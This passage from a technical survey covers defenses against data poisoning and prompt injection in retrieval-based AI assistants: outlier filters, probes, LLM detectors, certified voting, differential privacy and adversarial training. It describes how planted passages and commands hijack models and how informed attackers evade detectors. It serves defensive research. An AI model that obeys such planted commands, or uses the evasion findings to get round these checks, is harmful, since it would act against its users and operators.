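An attacker can also make poisoned data look ordinary. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that closely resembled clean ones in the network's representation. The spectral method flagged 135 images in each test. Flagging that many at random would be expected to catch at least 15 of the 100 poisoned images, but in most tests the method caught none, so the poisoned images looked more typical than the clean ones.

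Current filters look for features that an attack needs in order to work. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a small set of poisoned items can change a model only if the items share a pattern and reinforce one another in training. Their filter for image-text data therefore looks for phrases that recur across the dataset and for images whose captions don't match those of similar images. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned items and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some attackers who knew the method, and it also deleted clean data from datasets that contained no poison.

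The same reasoning is less useful for finding injected text in a context. The *LongPIBench* results show that one command can take over a model's answer, so an attacker does not need to repeat it and leaves no shared pattern to find.

### Outliers among ten passages

Outlier tests are weaker in small samples because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among n numbers, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 2.85 for 10 numbers and about 71 for 5,000. If nine pages list a price of 12 euros, the tenth is 2.85 standard deviations from the mean whether it lists 30 or 3,000. A filter that flags anything beyond three standard deviations would therefore never flag one page among ten.

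The problem is worse for text because filters usually compare passages by their embeddings, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent meaning. Ten passages are too few to show how legitimate text normally varies across so many dimensions, so a legitimate page on an unusual subject may look as strange as a planted one.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of similar passages rather than isolated outliers. Attackers often plant several passages that support the same false answer, and these tend to be more alike than legitimate passages are. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages, drops near-duplicates, clusters the rest by embedding, and deletes the most suspicious cluster of at least three passages. It treats clusters as more suspicious if they are larger, tighter and more relevant to the question.

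With five planted passages per question, one standard attack succeeded in 1% to 8% of cases on average, depending on the dataset, and the filter removed 3% to 10% of the honest passages. However, GuardRAG keeps a lone planted passage, which is the easiest case for a defense that takes a vote among passages. It could also wrongly flag nine honest museum pages as a coordinated attack. To reduce that risk, the method doesn't group passages when the clustering threshold it calculates is too loose.

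Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, use the user's question as a reference point, since the attacker can't change it. Their filter splits the retrieved text into spans of about a sentence and chooses those that score highest on

−½ log(1 − c²) − αV,

where c is the cosine similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the chosen spans, and V is the variance among those spans. The first term, an estimate of mutual information, rewards relevance. The second penalizes spans that don't fit with the others.

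Phan and colleagues built a dataset to measure the effect of length, with 694 questions that each have a short context and a long one. A language model expanded the short contexts to about 4,000 words on the same topic without repeating the answer. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B. The first three rows are averages over five kinds of attack, and the last row is for an attacker who knew exactly how MINE works.

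| Defense | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Clustering of passages | 52% | 81% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| MINE, informed attacker | 5% | 23% |

More text gave the clustering filter more items to compare, but this did not help it. According to Phan and colleagues, clustering ignores the question, so it can't pick out the injection among so many more candidates. The effect of length depends on the model, though, and with Qwen3-30B clustering did about equally well at both lengths. MINE did worse against the informed attacker in long contexts, perhaps partly because it kept 40 spans there instead of five, which left more room for planted text.

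MINE works best when the command is unrelated to the question, such as a request for a shoe advertisement in a text about architecture. The reseller's false price is relevant to the visitor's question, so MINE has no basis for dropping it.

### Learning beforehand what normal text looks like

A detector doesn't have to judge a passage only against the nine others. Its developers can train it on many examples beforehand, which avoids the small-sample problem. Perplexity filters use a language model that has already learned what ordinary text is like. If a passage has T tokens, its perplexity is

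exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. Strings of odd characters produced by an automated search have high perplexity. A command in plain English does not, and Phan and colleagues call such filters brittle for this reason: an attacker can simply reword the text.

Developers can also train probes, like those Ye and colleagues used, to detect injections from the internal values of the assistant's own model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) computes a score, w · h + b, from the hidden state h just before the model starts its reply. It trains w and b so that the score is high when the context contains an injection. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

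Probes of this kind score close to 1, but Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that much of the score can come from shortcuts. In the standard test, injections tend to appear at certain points in a conversation and make the tool's result longer. A classifier given only positions and lengths scored 0.91 to 0.98.

They then tested the probes on harmless cases that closely matched the attacks. Across six open models, the median probe flagged 80% of conversations identical to an attacked one but without the injection. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, the retrained probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed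 low, but at the default threshold the probes caught only 58% of commands written as plain text. Kale and Vishwanath did not test the probes against attackers who try to evade them.

### Asking another model

An operator can also ask a language model whether a text contains an injection. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a monitor model both the untrusted text and the assistant's response. The monitor must report any planted command it finds, even if the assistant ignored it. It treats unrequested tasks in the response as evidence of an attack.

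Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, studied a group of LLM-based detectors that had been nearly perfect on standard tests. Their detection rate fell as low as 1.5% against an attacker who knew how they worked. The detector reads the attacker's text in the same context as its own instructions, so that text can influence its verdict as well as the assistant's answer.

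Asking a model to cite its sources has the same weakness. When Wang, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which passages supported a false answer, 88% of those it named on one dataset were planted. Adding a request not to cite the planted passages lowered that share to 50%. Filters based on embeddings or probes don't follow instructions, but an informed attacker can still write text that scores well on them, as the MINE results show.

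### Before the answer and after the harm

Outlier filters, probes and model-based detectors can examine text before the assistant answers. TracLLM and AttnTrace start from an answer that someone suspects, so they suit investigations. It is acceptable for them to take seconds or minutes because they run only on suspicious cases, whereas a filter must check every document. An operator can also use them to find which page to remove from a collection or which note to delete from memory.

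Tracing can help a detector if the software holds back each response until the check is done. In one test, DataSentinel, a detector not trained on long contexts, flagged every clean long context. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type, compared with none when it flagged everything.

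Even a much lower false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches every injection but also flags 1% of clean documents. Out of 100,000 documents, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 999. Only 9% of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of documents with injections, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

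πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.1%. At 6%, fewer than 2% would be.

The harm from a false alarm depends on where the filter is used. A large training set can usually lose 5% of its clean items without much harm. If an assistant deletes every flagged page, a 1% false-alarm rate removes at least one clean page from nearly 10% of ten-page contexts, and that page may be the only one with the answer.

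Operators therefore often use a fast filter first and send only the flagged documents to a slower check. In the example, the second check would process 1,099 documents instead of 100,000. At one second each, that takes 18 minutes instead of 28 hours. If the second check also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first filter's, about ten false alarms would remain alongside the 100 real injections. But the errors may not be independent, because a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a museum page telling visitors to book ahead, can trigger both. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes still flagged 33% of such harmless instructions at the default threshold.

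## Splitting the context and taking a vote

Another defense from poisoning research, unlike filters and detectors, doesn't depend on distinguishing planted text from legitimate text. The defender divides the data into parts, gets a separate answer from each part and takes a vote. An attacker who controls a few items can then corrupt only a few votes, however persuasive those items are.

### Votes among separately trained models

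*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied this idea to image classifiers. The method assigns each training image to one of m groups using a hash function, which computes a fixed number from the image. It then trains a separate network on each group and outputs the class with the most votes. An image's group depends only on the image itself, so an attacker cannot move it by adding or removing other images. Training uses fixed random seeds and a fixed order of images, so the same group always produces the same network.

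Adding or removing one training item therefore changes at most one vote. That can narrow the winner's lead by two, since the winner may lose a vote that the runner-up gains. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the answer cannot change as long as the number of additions and removals is at most

(v₁ − v₂)/2,

rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, it counts as having one extra vote.

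Unlike the bounds of Kearns and Li, this certificate applies to one particular answer. It also assumes nothing about how honest data are distributed.

On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, the certificates covered more than 500 added or removed images for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they covered only nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs about s clean examples to answer accurately, no defense can tolerate more than roughly N/s poisoned examples out of N, which would explain such a difference. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided each network learns from as few examples as possible. Retrieval can be a favorable case because a single passage often contains the whole answer.

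### Ten passages, ten votes

An operator can apply the same method to retrieved passages without training anything. The model answers the question once for each passage, reading each one in a separate context. Suppose ten passages about the museum produce seven votes for a ticket price of 12 euros, two for 10 euros and one for 15. The attacker does the most damage by replacing passages that support 12 euros with passages that support 10.

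| Passages replaced | 12 euros | 10 euros | 15 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

With a lead of five votes, the answer stays the same if any two passages are replaced, but replacing three can change it. Each replaced passage stays in its own slot, so it affects only one vote. Levine and Feizi would count an altered training image as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may join another.

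The certificate is useful even though the operator sees only the votes cast after any attack. If at most two of the ten passages are planted, replacing them with the honest passages they displaced could not change the winner, so the answer is the one the honest passages would have given. That answer may still be wrong, for instance if seven honest pages list last year's price.

Reading each passage separately also limits what an injected instruction can do. The instruction may completely control the answer from its own passage, but that answer counts as only one vote. Language models have no such cap on each item's influence, and in a shared context one instruction can outweigh thousands of words of legitimate text. The position of the planted passage also stops mattering, because each passage is alone in its context.

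### Combining answers in free text

A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions, but with free-form answers it would count "12 euros" and "Admission costs 12 euros" as different. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG to combine answers like these. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups of consecutive search results, with one passage per group by default, and gets a separate response from each group. It then combines the responses in one of two ways.

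The first method, keyword aggregation, needs only the text of the responses, so it works with closed models. The model answers from each group, or says "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. The software discards those non-answers and extracts keywords from the remaining r responses, counting each keyword at most once per response. For short answers, it keeps the keywords that appear in at least

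min(0.2r, 3)

responses. The model then answers the question again from an alphabetical list of these keywords, without seeing any passages.

With ten responses, a keyword must appear in at least two to reach the final prompt. If only the reseller's page leads to "30 euros", that price is left out. The name of the reseller's shop is left out too, even if the model obeyed a command on the page when it read that page alone.

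The second method, decoding aggregation, combines the groups at every token. The model computes next-token probabilities from each group separately, and the software adds them. If the top token's total exceeds the second's by more than a threshold η, the software chooses that token. Otherwise it uses the token that the model predicts without any passages. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, but it preserves more information in long answers than a list of keywords does.

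A probability cannot exceed 1, so each planted passage can reduce the leading token's margin by at most 1. Suppose nine honest passages give "12" a total of 7.5 and "10" a total of 0.6. The margin is 6.9, and one planted passage can reduce it to no less than 5.9. With η = 0, the setting for short answers, the software still chooses "12".

### Computing the certificate

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, the defense and the question, and can write anything in k planted passages, which displace the k lowest-ranked honest passages. Testing every possible attack is impossible because there are infinitely many texts. The certificate works because the aggregation methods leave only a limited number of possible final answers.

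For keyword aggregation, the procedure collects the responses from the remaining honest passages and sorts their keywords into three groups. Some keywords have enough support to pass the threshold whatever the attacker does. Others have so little that they would fall short even with k extra responses. The attacker can determine whether the rest pass. The procedure tries every combination of these remaining keywords, and the model answers from each resulting keyword list. It repeats this for every number of planted passages that might produce a response, since that number affects the threshold.

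Suppose nine honest responses include "12 euros" eight times, "students" once and "Sunday" once, and the attacker controls a tenth passage. If that passage produces a response, the threshold is two. "12 euros" always stays on the list, and any new keyword from the attacker is counted only once. The attacker can keep or drop each of the other two keywords, so there are four possible lists. If the model's answer contains the correct price for all four, the question counts as certified. If the attacker controlled more than 15 keywords, there would be over 32,000 lists, and the procedure would stop without certifying the question.

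For decoding aggregation, the procedure checks the margin at each token. With η = 4 and one planted passage, a margin above 5 guarantees that the model outputs the leading token, and a margin of 3 or less guarantees that it outputs the token predicted without passages. For margins in between, the attacker can force either of these tokens but no other, so the procedure follows both branches. With η = 0, there is no middle range, and certification fails if the margin is 1 or less.

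These calculations require the honest passages and the correct answer, so an operator can use them to measure the system's robustness on a test set but cannot run them on a live question. The operator can compute the margin of a simple vote in both cases.

### RobustRAG's results

In the main experiments, Xiang and colleagues used ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted, and put each passage in its own group. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each figure is based on 100 questions.

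| Task | Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 29% |

Without a defense, Mistral got 69% of the short-answer questions on RealtimeQA right, and none of its answers had a certificate. Keyword aggregation therefore did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. The certificates covered almost twice as many questions in the multiple-choice version, where a simple vote was enough to combine the answers.

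Certified accuracy is a worst-case figure. Mistral with the keyword method still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly when attacked with either a prompt injection or a planted false passage. A better attack might lower that figure, but never below the certified 38% with one planted passage. Across the experiments, RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90% in the worst cases to about 10%. For example, prompt injection against Llama 2 on RealtimeQA succeeded 97% of the time without a defense, 12% with keywords and 5% with decoding.

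Certified accuracy fell as the number of planted passages rose, and reached zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten. Larger groups give each response more information, but one planted passage then corrupts a larger share of the vote. Putting three passages in each group recovered the seven points of accuracy that Mistral had lost with decoding aggregation, but it also produced fewer certificates.

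In the longest task, writing short biographies, some certificates were only estimates. The attacker could produce so many different responses that Xiang and colleagues scored only a random sample of 100, which may not have included the worst one.

### Choosing passages by geometry

Two systems from 2026 select passages before the model answers, so it answers only once. Both choose them by distances between embeddings or internal values, and their guarantees cover less than RobustRAG's.

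*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible subsets of three. It represents each subset by joining its passages' embeddings, then looks for the subset with more than half of the others packed most tightly around it. The model answers from a weighted average of the three embeddings in that subset. For closed models, Llama-3-8B first turns the average back into text.

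The guarantee again depends on a majority, but a majority of clean subsets is harder to keep than a majority of honest passages. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets of three are clean, meaning they contain no planted passage. With two, only 20 are clean, and the guarantee no longer applies, although six of the eight passages are honest. Tan and colleagues also tested 20 passages, four of them planted, which left 49% of subsets of three and 28% of subsets of five clean. Attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time, but the guarantee cannot explain this because fewer than half of the subsets were clean.

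The theorem limits the angle between the chosen embeddings with and without the attack. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the limit averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) against a standard attack. Embeddings that far apart have a cosine similarity of 0.33, so an attack within the limit could still produce a completely different answer. Tan and colleagues write that their method does not assume a strict separation between clean and planted passages, but in their appendix they assume one to guarantee that the method selects a clean subset. They designed the defense for false passages, not injected instructions.

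*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao et al., 2026) appends each retrieved passage to the question and measures how the passage changes the internal state of a separate encoder model. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. Like the ordinary median, this point resists corruption of fewer than half the items. The method then drops passages far from the median or from their neighbors, leaving at most half of the retrieved passages for the assistant's model to read together.

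Quan and colleagues prove that the selected passages include no planted ones if a majority of the passages are honest, the honest passages cluster tightly, and the planted passages are far enough from all the honest ones in the encoder's embedding space. An operator cannot check the last two conditions without already knowing which passages are planted. An attacker would try to violate them, and Quan and colleagues leave open what happens if the attacker can query the encoder.

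| System | What the guarantee covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The correct answer appears in every possible response | At most k planted passages |
| PRA-RAG | The chosen embedding moves by a limited angle | More than half of all subsets are clean |
| RAGSentinel | The selected passages are all honest | Honest majority; planted passages stand apart in the encoder |

RAGSentinel nonetheless did well in tests, including against prompt injection. With one planted passage among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several passages, a standard attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 9% of the time against RAGSentinel and 30% against RobustRAG. But if RAGSentinel misses a planted command, the model reads it alongside the legitimate passages and it may dominate the answer, whereas in RobustRAG the command still has only one vote.

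### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy is another way to get a certificate. It was developed to prevent anyone from learning much about a single person's data from the output of a calculation, which requires the output to depend only slightly on any one item. A defender against poisoning wants the same property.

The guarantee applies to a randomized procedure M, such as a vote with added noise. M is differentially private with parameter λ if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one item and any set of outputs E,

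Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^λ · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E].

A smaller λ means a stronger guarantee. If k items change, the factor e^λ applies once for each item, giving e^(kλ). This property is called group privacy.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned group privacy into a certificate for models that many users train together without sharing their data. Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. After an attacker changes k items, the first is still at least e^(−kλ)p₁ and the second is at most e^(kλ)p₂. The most likely answer therefore stays the same if

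k < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2λ).

Suppose p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The right-hand side is ln 8, or 2.08, so the answer is certified against two changed items. In the worst case, two changes bring the probabilities to 0.29 and 0.27, which leaves the original answer barely ahead. Three changes could bring them to 0.18 and 0.45. The full definition also allows a small probability of failure, which reduces the certified number slightly. Even with two changes, a single run may give the wrong answer, so the system has to repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

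Lowering λ does not always help, because it requires more noise, which brings the probabilities closer together. If λ fell to 0.25 and the probabilities stayed the same, the certificate would cover four items. If the extra noise changed them to 0.5 and 0.3, it would cover only one. Xie and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments, where moderately strong privacy gave better certificates than very strong privacy.

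*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) describes earlier systems that split the demonstrations into separate sets, get a prediction from each and combine the predictions in a differentially private vote. Because of group privacy, such a vote also limits the combined effect of any k demonstrations, whether they contain false labels or commands.

In a short context, though, a plain vote gives a better certificate. A standard way to make a vote private is to choose from a fixed list of answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λv/2), where v is an answer's number of votes. With votes of 7, 2 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities are 66%, 19% and 15%. Since ln(p₁/p₂) equals λ(v₁ − v₂)/2, the certificate becomes

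k < (v₁ − v₂)/4.

That covers one replaced passage, whatever the value of λ, while the plain vote covers two and adds no randomness.

Privacy is more useful when the combined results are not votes. Ngong and colleagues divide hundreds of demonstrations, each an image with a question and answer, into separate groups. They record the model's internal values for each group, scale down any that are too large, average them and add noise. They then insert the noisy average into the model in place of the demonstrations for all later questions. With a privacy parameter of 1, the model correctly answered about 50% of blind users' questions about their photographs, compared with 55% without privacy and 35% without demonstrations. At that setting, however, certifying an answer against even one changed demonstration would require the top answer to be more than seven times as probable as the runner-up.

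Ngong and colleagues consider someone who queries the model to learn about private demonstrations. They did not design their method as a defense against prompt injection, do not consider someone who plants false demonstrations, and report no certificates against planted text. The mathematics would carry over, but experiments are needed to show how many planted demonstrations the method could certify against at a useful level of accuracy.

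### Certificates for poisoned text generators

A vote on each passage protects the context but assumes the model itself is sound. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify text generators against poison in their fine-tuning data. Like Levine and Feizi, they train separate models on separate parts of the data, then have the models vote on each token.

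Text creates two difficulties that image labels do not. A change to one token affects every token after it, so certifying each token separately is not enough. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting a reply with "To" instead of "You". Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means no token changes, from validity, which means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output.

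Validity is easier to certify because the attacker must gather enough votes for one chosen output. In the museum vote, replacing three passages can change the answer from 12 euros to 10, which already has two votes. A price of 30 euros starts with none, so after three replacements it would still trail 12 euros by three votes to four, and the reseller would need to replace a fourth passage. An operator who mainly wants to prevent one action, such as a payment to a stranger, could use the same calculation.

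In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each. For the median test question, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to cause a different tool call. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, because all 500 models had to run.

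Longer outputs are harder to keep stable. In another test, 20 copies of a one-billion-parameter model learned from separate parts of a dataset of human preferences. On average, the stability certificates covered the first six tokens of a response when there was one poisoned example, and less than one token when there were nine. The validity certificates covered more, about 21 tokens and nine tokens respectively.

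These certificates do not cover prompt injection, as Ghitu and Wicker point out. All 500 models could have clean training data and still follow the same command in a retrieved page, because each would receive that page. Protection against both attacks would require splitting the context as well as the training data, which multiplies the computation needed. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives joint certificates for changes to the training data and to the test input. So far these apply to small image classifiers and to slight changes in the image, whereas an injected passage can contain any text.

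### When there is too little to vote on

All these methods require honest passages to outnumber planted ones, and only passages that help answer the question count. If one honest page gives the museum's ticket price, eight describe its paintings and the tenth belongs to the reseller, the vote is tied at one to one. The contamination fraction ε is 0.1 among all ten pages but 0.5 among the two that give a price. RobustRAG's keyword threshold has a similar weakness. With five or fewer responses, the threshold drops to one or less, so keywords from a single planted page reach the final prompt.

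Voting also does badly on questions that require several passages. To say whether the museum is cheaper than the aquarium, the model needs both prices, which may be in different passages. In Quan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 73% to 57% when there was no attack. Larger groups help only if the necessary passages fall into the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones and voting on each, but leave this to future work. However, separating the passages also disrupts attacks that divide a false answer among several of them, since the model never reads the pieces together.

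The amount of computation rises with the number of groups, though less than proportionally, because each call reads a shorter text. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as without a defense. In Quan and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, RobustRAG took about 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.5 seconds without a defense and 1.0 seconds with RAGSentinel.

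Many assistants never have ten passages to compare. An agent that reads a single email to find its user's tasks has only one source. Splitting the email into paragraphs would produce more votes, but an attacker who wrote the email could control all of them.

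## Training models to resist injected text, and adding trusted examples

An assistant that reads a single email has no other passages to compare it with, so the model itself must recognize that a command in the email does not come from its user. Developers train models to do this by exposing them to attacks. In the data-poisoning analogy, this training changes the learner, which is the function f in ŷ = f(S, x) that turns a context S and a question x into an answer.

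Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low error on normal contexts. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error on the worst context an attacker could produce:

min over θ of the average of [max over S′ of loss(f_θ(S′, x), y)].

Here y is the right answer and S′ is any version of S that the attacker could write. Nobody can compute the maximum over S′ for text, so developers train against the strongest attacks they can find. In regression experiments by Anwar and colleagues, models trained this way against 3 corrupted demonstrations also resisted attacks with 7.

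### A theorem about altered questions

Kumano proves that adversarial training can produce the best possible robust learner when all the demonstrations are clean and the attacker alters only the query, moving it by at most a fixed distance b. In the museum example, all ten pages would be truthful and the attacker could only slightly reword the visitor's question. The theorem therefore doesn't cover poisoned contexts, but it does show what adversarial training can change in a learner.

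Each task has two classes, labeled +1 and −1, whose inputs follow bell curves with opposite means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The tasks differ by a random rotation, so the model must find the useful directions from the demonstrations. Without an attacker, the best classifier multiplies the input by the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which favor features with little variance. Against an attacker, the best weights are

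(Σ + cI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and the constant c grows with b. Adding c reduces the classifier's reliance on features that are consistent but small, because an attacker can erase a small feature with a small change.

Suppose the first feature has mean 1 and variance 0.1, the second has mean 3 and variance 9, and the attacker can move the query by 0.957, which makes c equal to 1.

| Classifier | Weights | Error on unaltered queries | Error on altered queries |
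|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 and 0.33 | 0.05% | 33% |
| Robust | 0.91 and 0.30 | 2.8% | 17% |

The standard classifier depends almost entirely on the first feature, which the attacker can nearly cancel. The robust classifier is somewhat less accurate on ordinary queries but has half the error under attack.

Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, trained adversarially on T tasks, comes close to the robust classifier on tasks it has never seen. Two layers are deep enough in the example. With N demonstrations in the context, the transformer's error exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order 1/√T + 1/N. With standard training, the error stays above the lowest possible even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, unless all the useful directions have the same variance.

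Robust prediction also needs more demonstrations than standard prediction. To come within the same fixed margin of the best possible error, standard prediction needs one demonstration, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, that is about ten, ignoring constants. The loss of ordinary accuracy also appeared in experiments on images. When six-layer transformers had to tell apart pairs of classes from Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from 24% to 62% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 78% to 75%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 28% to 53% on altered images and fell from 77% to 67% on unaltered ones.

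### Teaching a model whose instructions count

To resist prompt injection, the learner must be able to treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them, which Kumano's model cannot do. Ordinary training already provides some of this ability. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that a chat model trains on system messages that it should obey, assistant messages that follow the developer's rules, and user or tool messages that may contain anything. It therefore learns to interpret text partly by its role label. Three training methods strengthen this distinction.

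In StruQ, which Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and colleagues introduced in 2024, the operator's software puts the instruction in one field and the untrusted text in another. It separates the fields with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the untrusted text. The developers then fine-tune the model on two kinds of example. Some contain an instruction, an ordinary document and the correct reply. In others, the document also contains an unrelated instruction, but the example reply answers only the instruction in the trusted field.

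SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, adds a bad reply to each example. The model gets a prompt x with a planted command, a preferred reply y₊ that does the user's task, and a rejected reply y₋ that obeys the command. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimizes

−log σ(β [log (π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log (π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))]).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one. StruQ's examples only make the preferred reply more likely, while SecAlign's also make the rejected one less likely. In Bayesian terms, SecAlign directly trains the log-odds between the user's task and the attacker's.

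The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, ranks several sources instead of two. The operator's system message comes first, then the user, then third-party text such as web pages and tool results. The model is trained to follow instructions from all levels when they are compatible, and to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction when they conflict. For the compatible cases, the researchers split one request into parts, such as "answer in Spanish" in the system message and a question about ticket prices from the user, and trained the model to reply as it should to the whole request. They treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as one to ignore.

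None of these methods sets explicit weights for different sources, but their intended effect resembles a weighted version of the earlier Bayesian sum:

log-odds of the attacker's task = prior log-odds + Σ wᵢeᵢ,

where eᵢ is the evidence from item i and wᵢ depends on who supplied it. In the earlier example, a planted command worth +12 raised the log-odds from −10 to +2, a probability of 88%. If training reduces the weight of commands in third-party text to 0.25, the command adds only 3, and the probability falls to 0.09%.

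This protection depends on correct labels. If the software pastes a web page into the user's message, the model again gives the injected command full weight. An attacker can also try to forge labels, which is why StruQ deletes the reserved markers. Ackerman and Panickssery tested the same precaution against demonstrations of bad behavior. Stripping out the official role labels stopped the attacks on three of four test sets, even without fine-tuning and with as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window. On one of those three, the researchers estimated that attacks would start to work on their fine-tuned model at about 256 demonstrations, which would need a context window four times as long.

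The reduced weight also applies only to commands. A model that gave all third-party text a low weight would be useless for answering questions about documents, so the training examples reward it for using the facts in them. The model may not follow the reseller's command to recommend a shop, but the false price of 30 euros still influences its answer. And a model may not apply what it learned to unfamiliar contexts. Meta SecAlign, for example, resisted nearly all attacks in short contexts but failed on long documents.

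### Attacks generated during training

A fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy for the model in training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that improves along with its targets. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls a specified part of the context, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Completing the task matters because a model that ignored everything it retrieved would be safe from injection but not useful.

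In scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning, like the fake reasoning that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. This type succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability in its tests.

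In poisoning terms, this approximates the max in the formula for adversarial training. It is much better than a fixed list of attacks, but a low failure rate against GPT-Red partly reflects how well the model learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, so attacks from other sources are a harder test.

### Current success rates

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23%. It also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. The security firm Gray Swan supplied 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, aimed at agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. With OpenAI's safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

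According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so we can't use these figures to rank their models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of newer Anthropic models, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

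These are large gains over the models in most of the experiments on long documents. But at a failure rate of 0.21%, an agent that met 1,000 independent attacks would still have an 88% chance of failing at least once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that persistent attackers have consistently evaded published defenses that mark off instructions from data, and that adaptive attacks have also defeated detectors of planted instructions.

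### One safety demonstration

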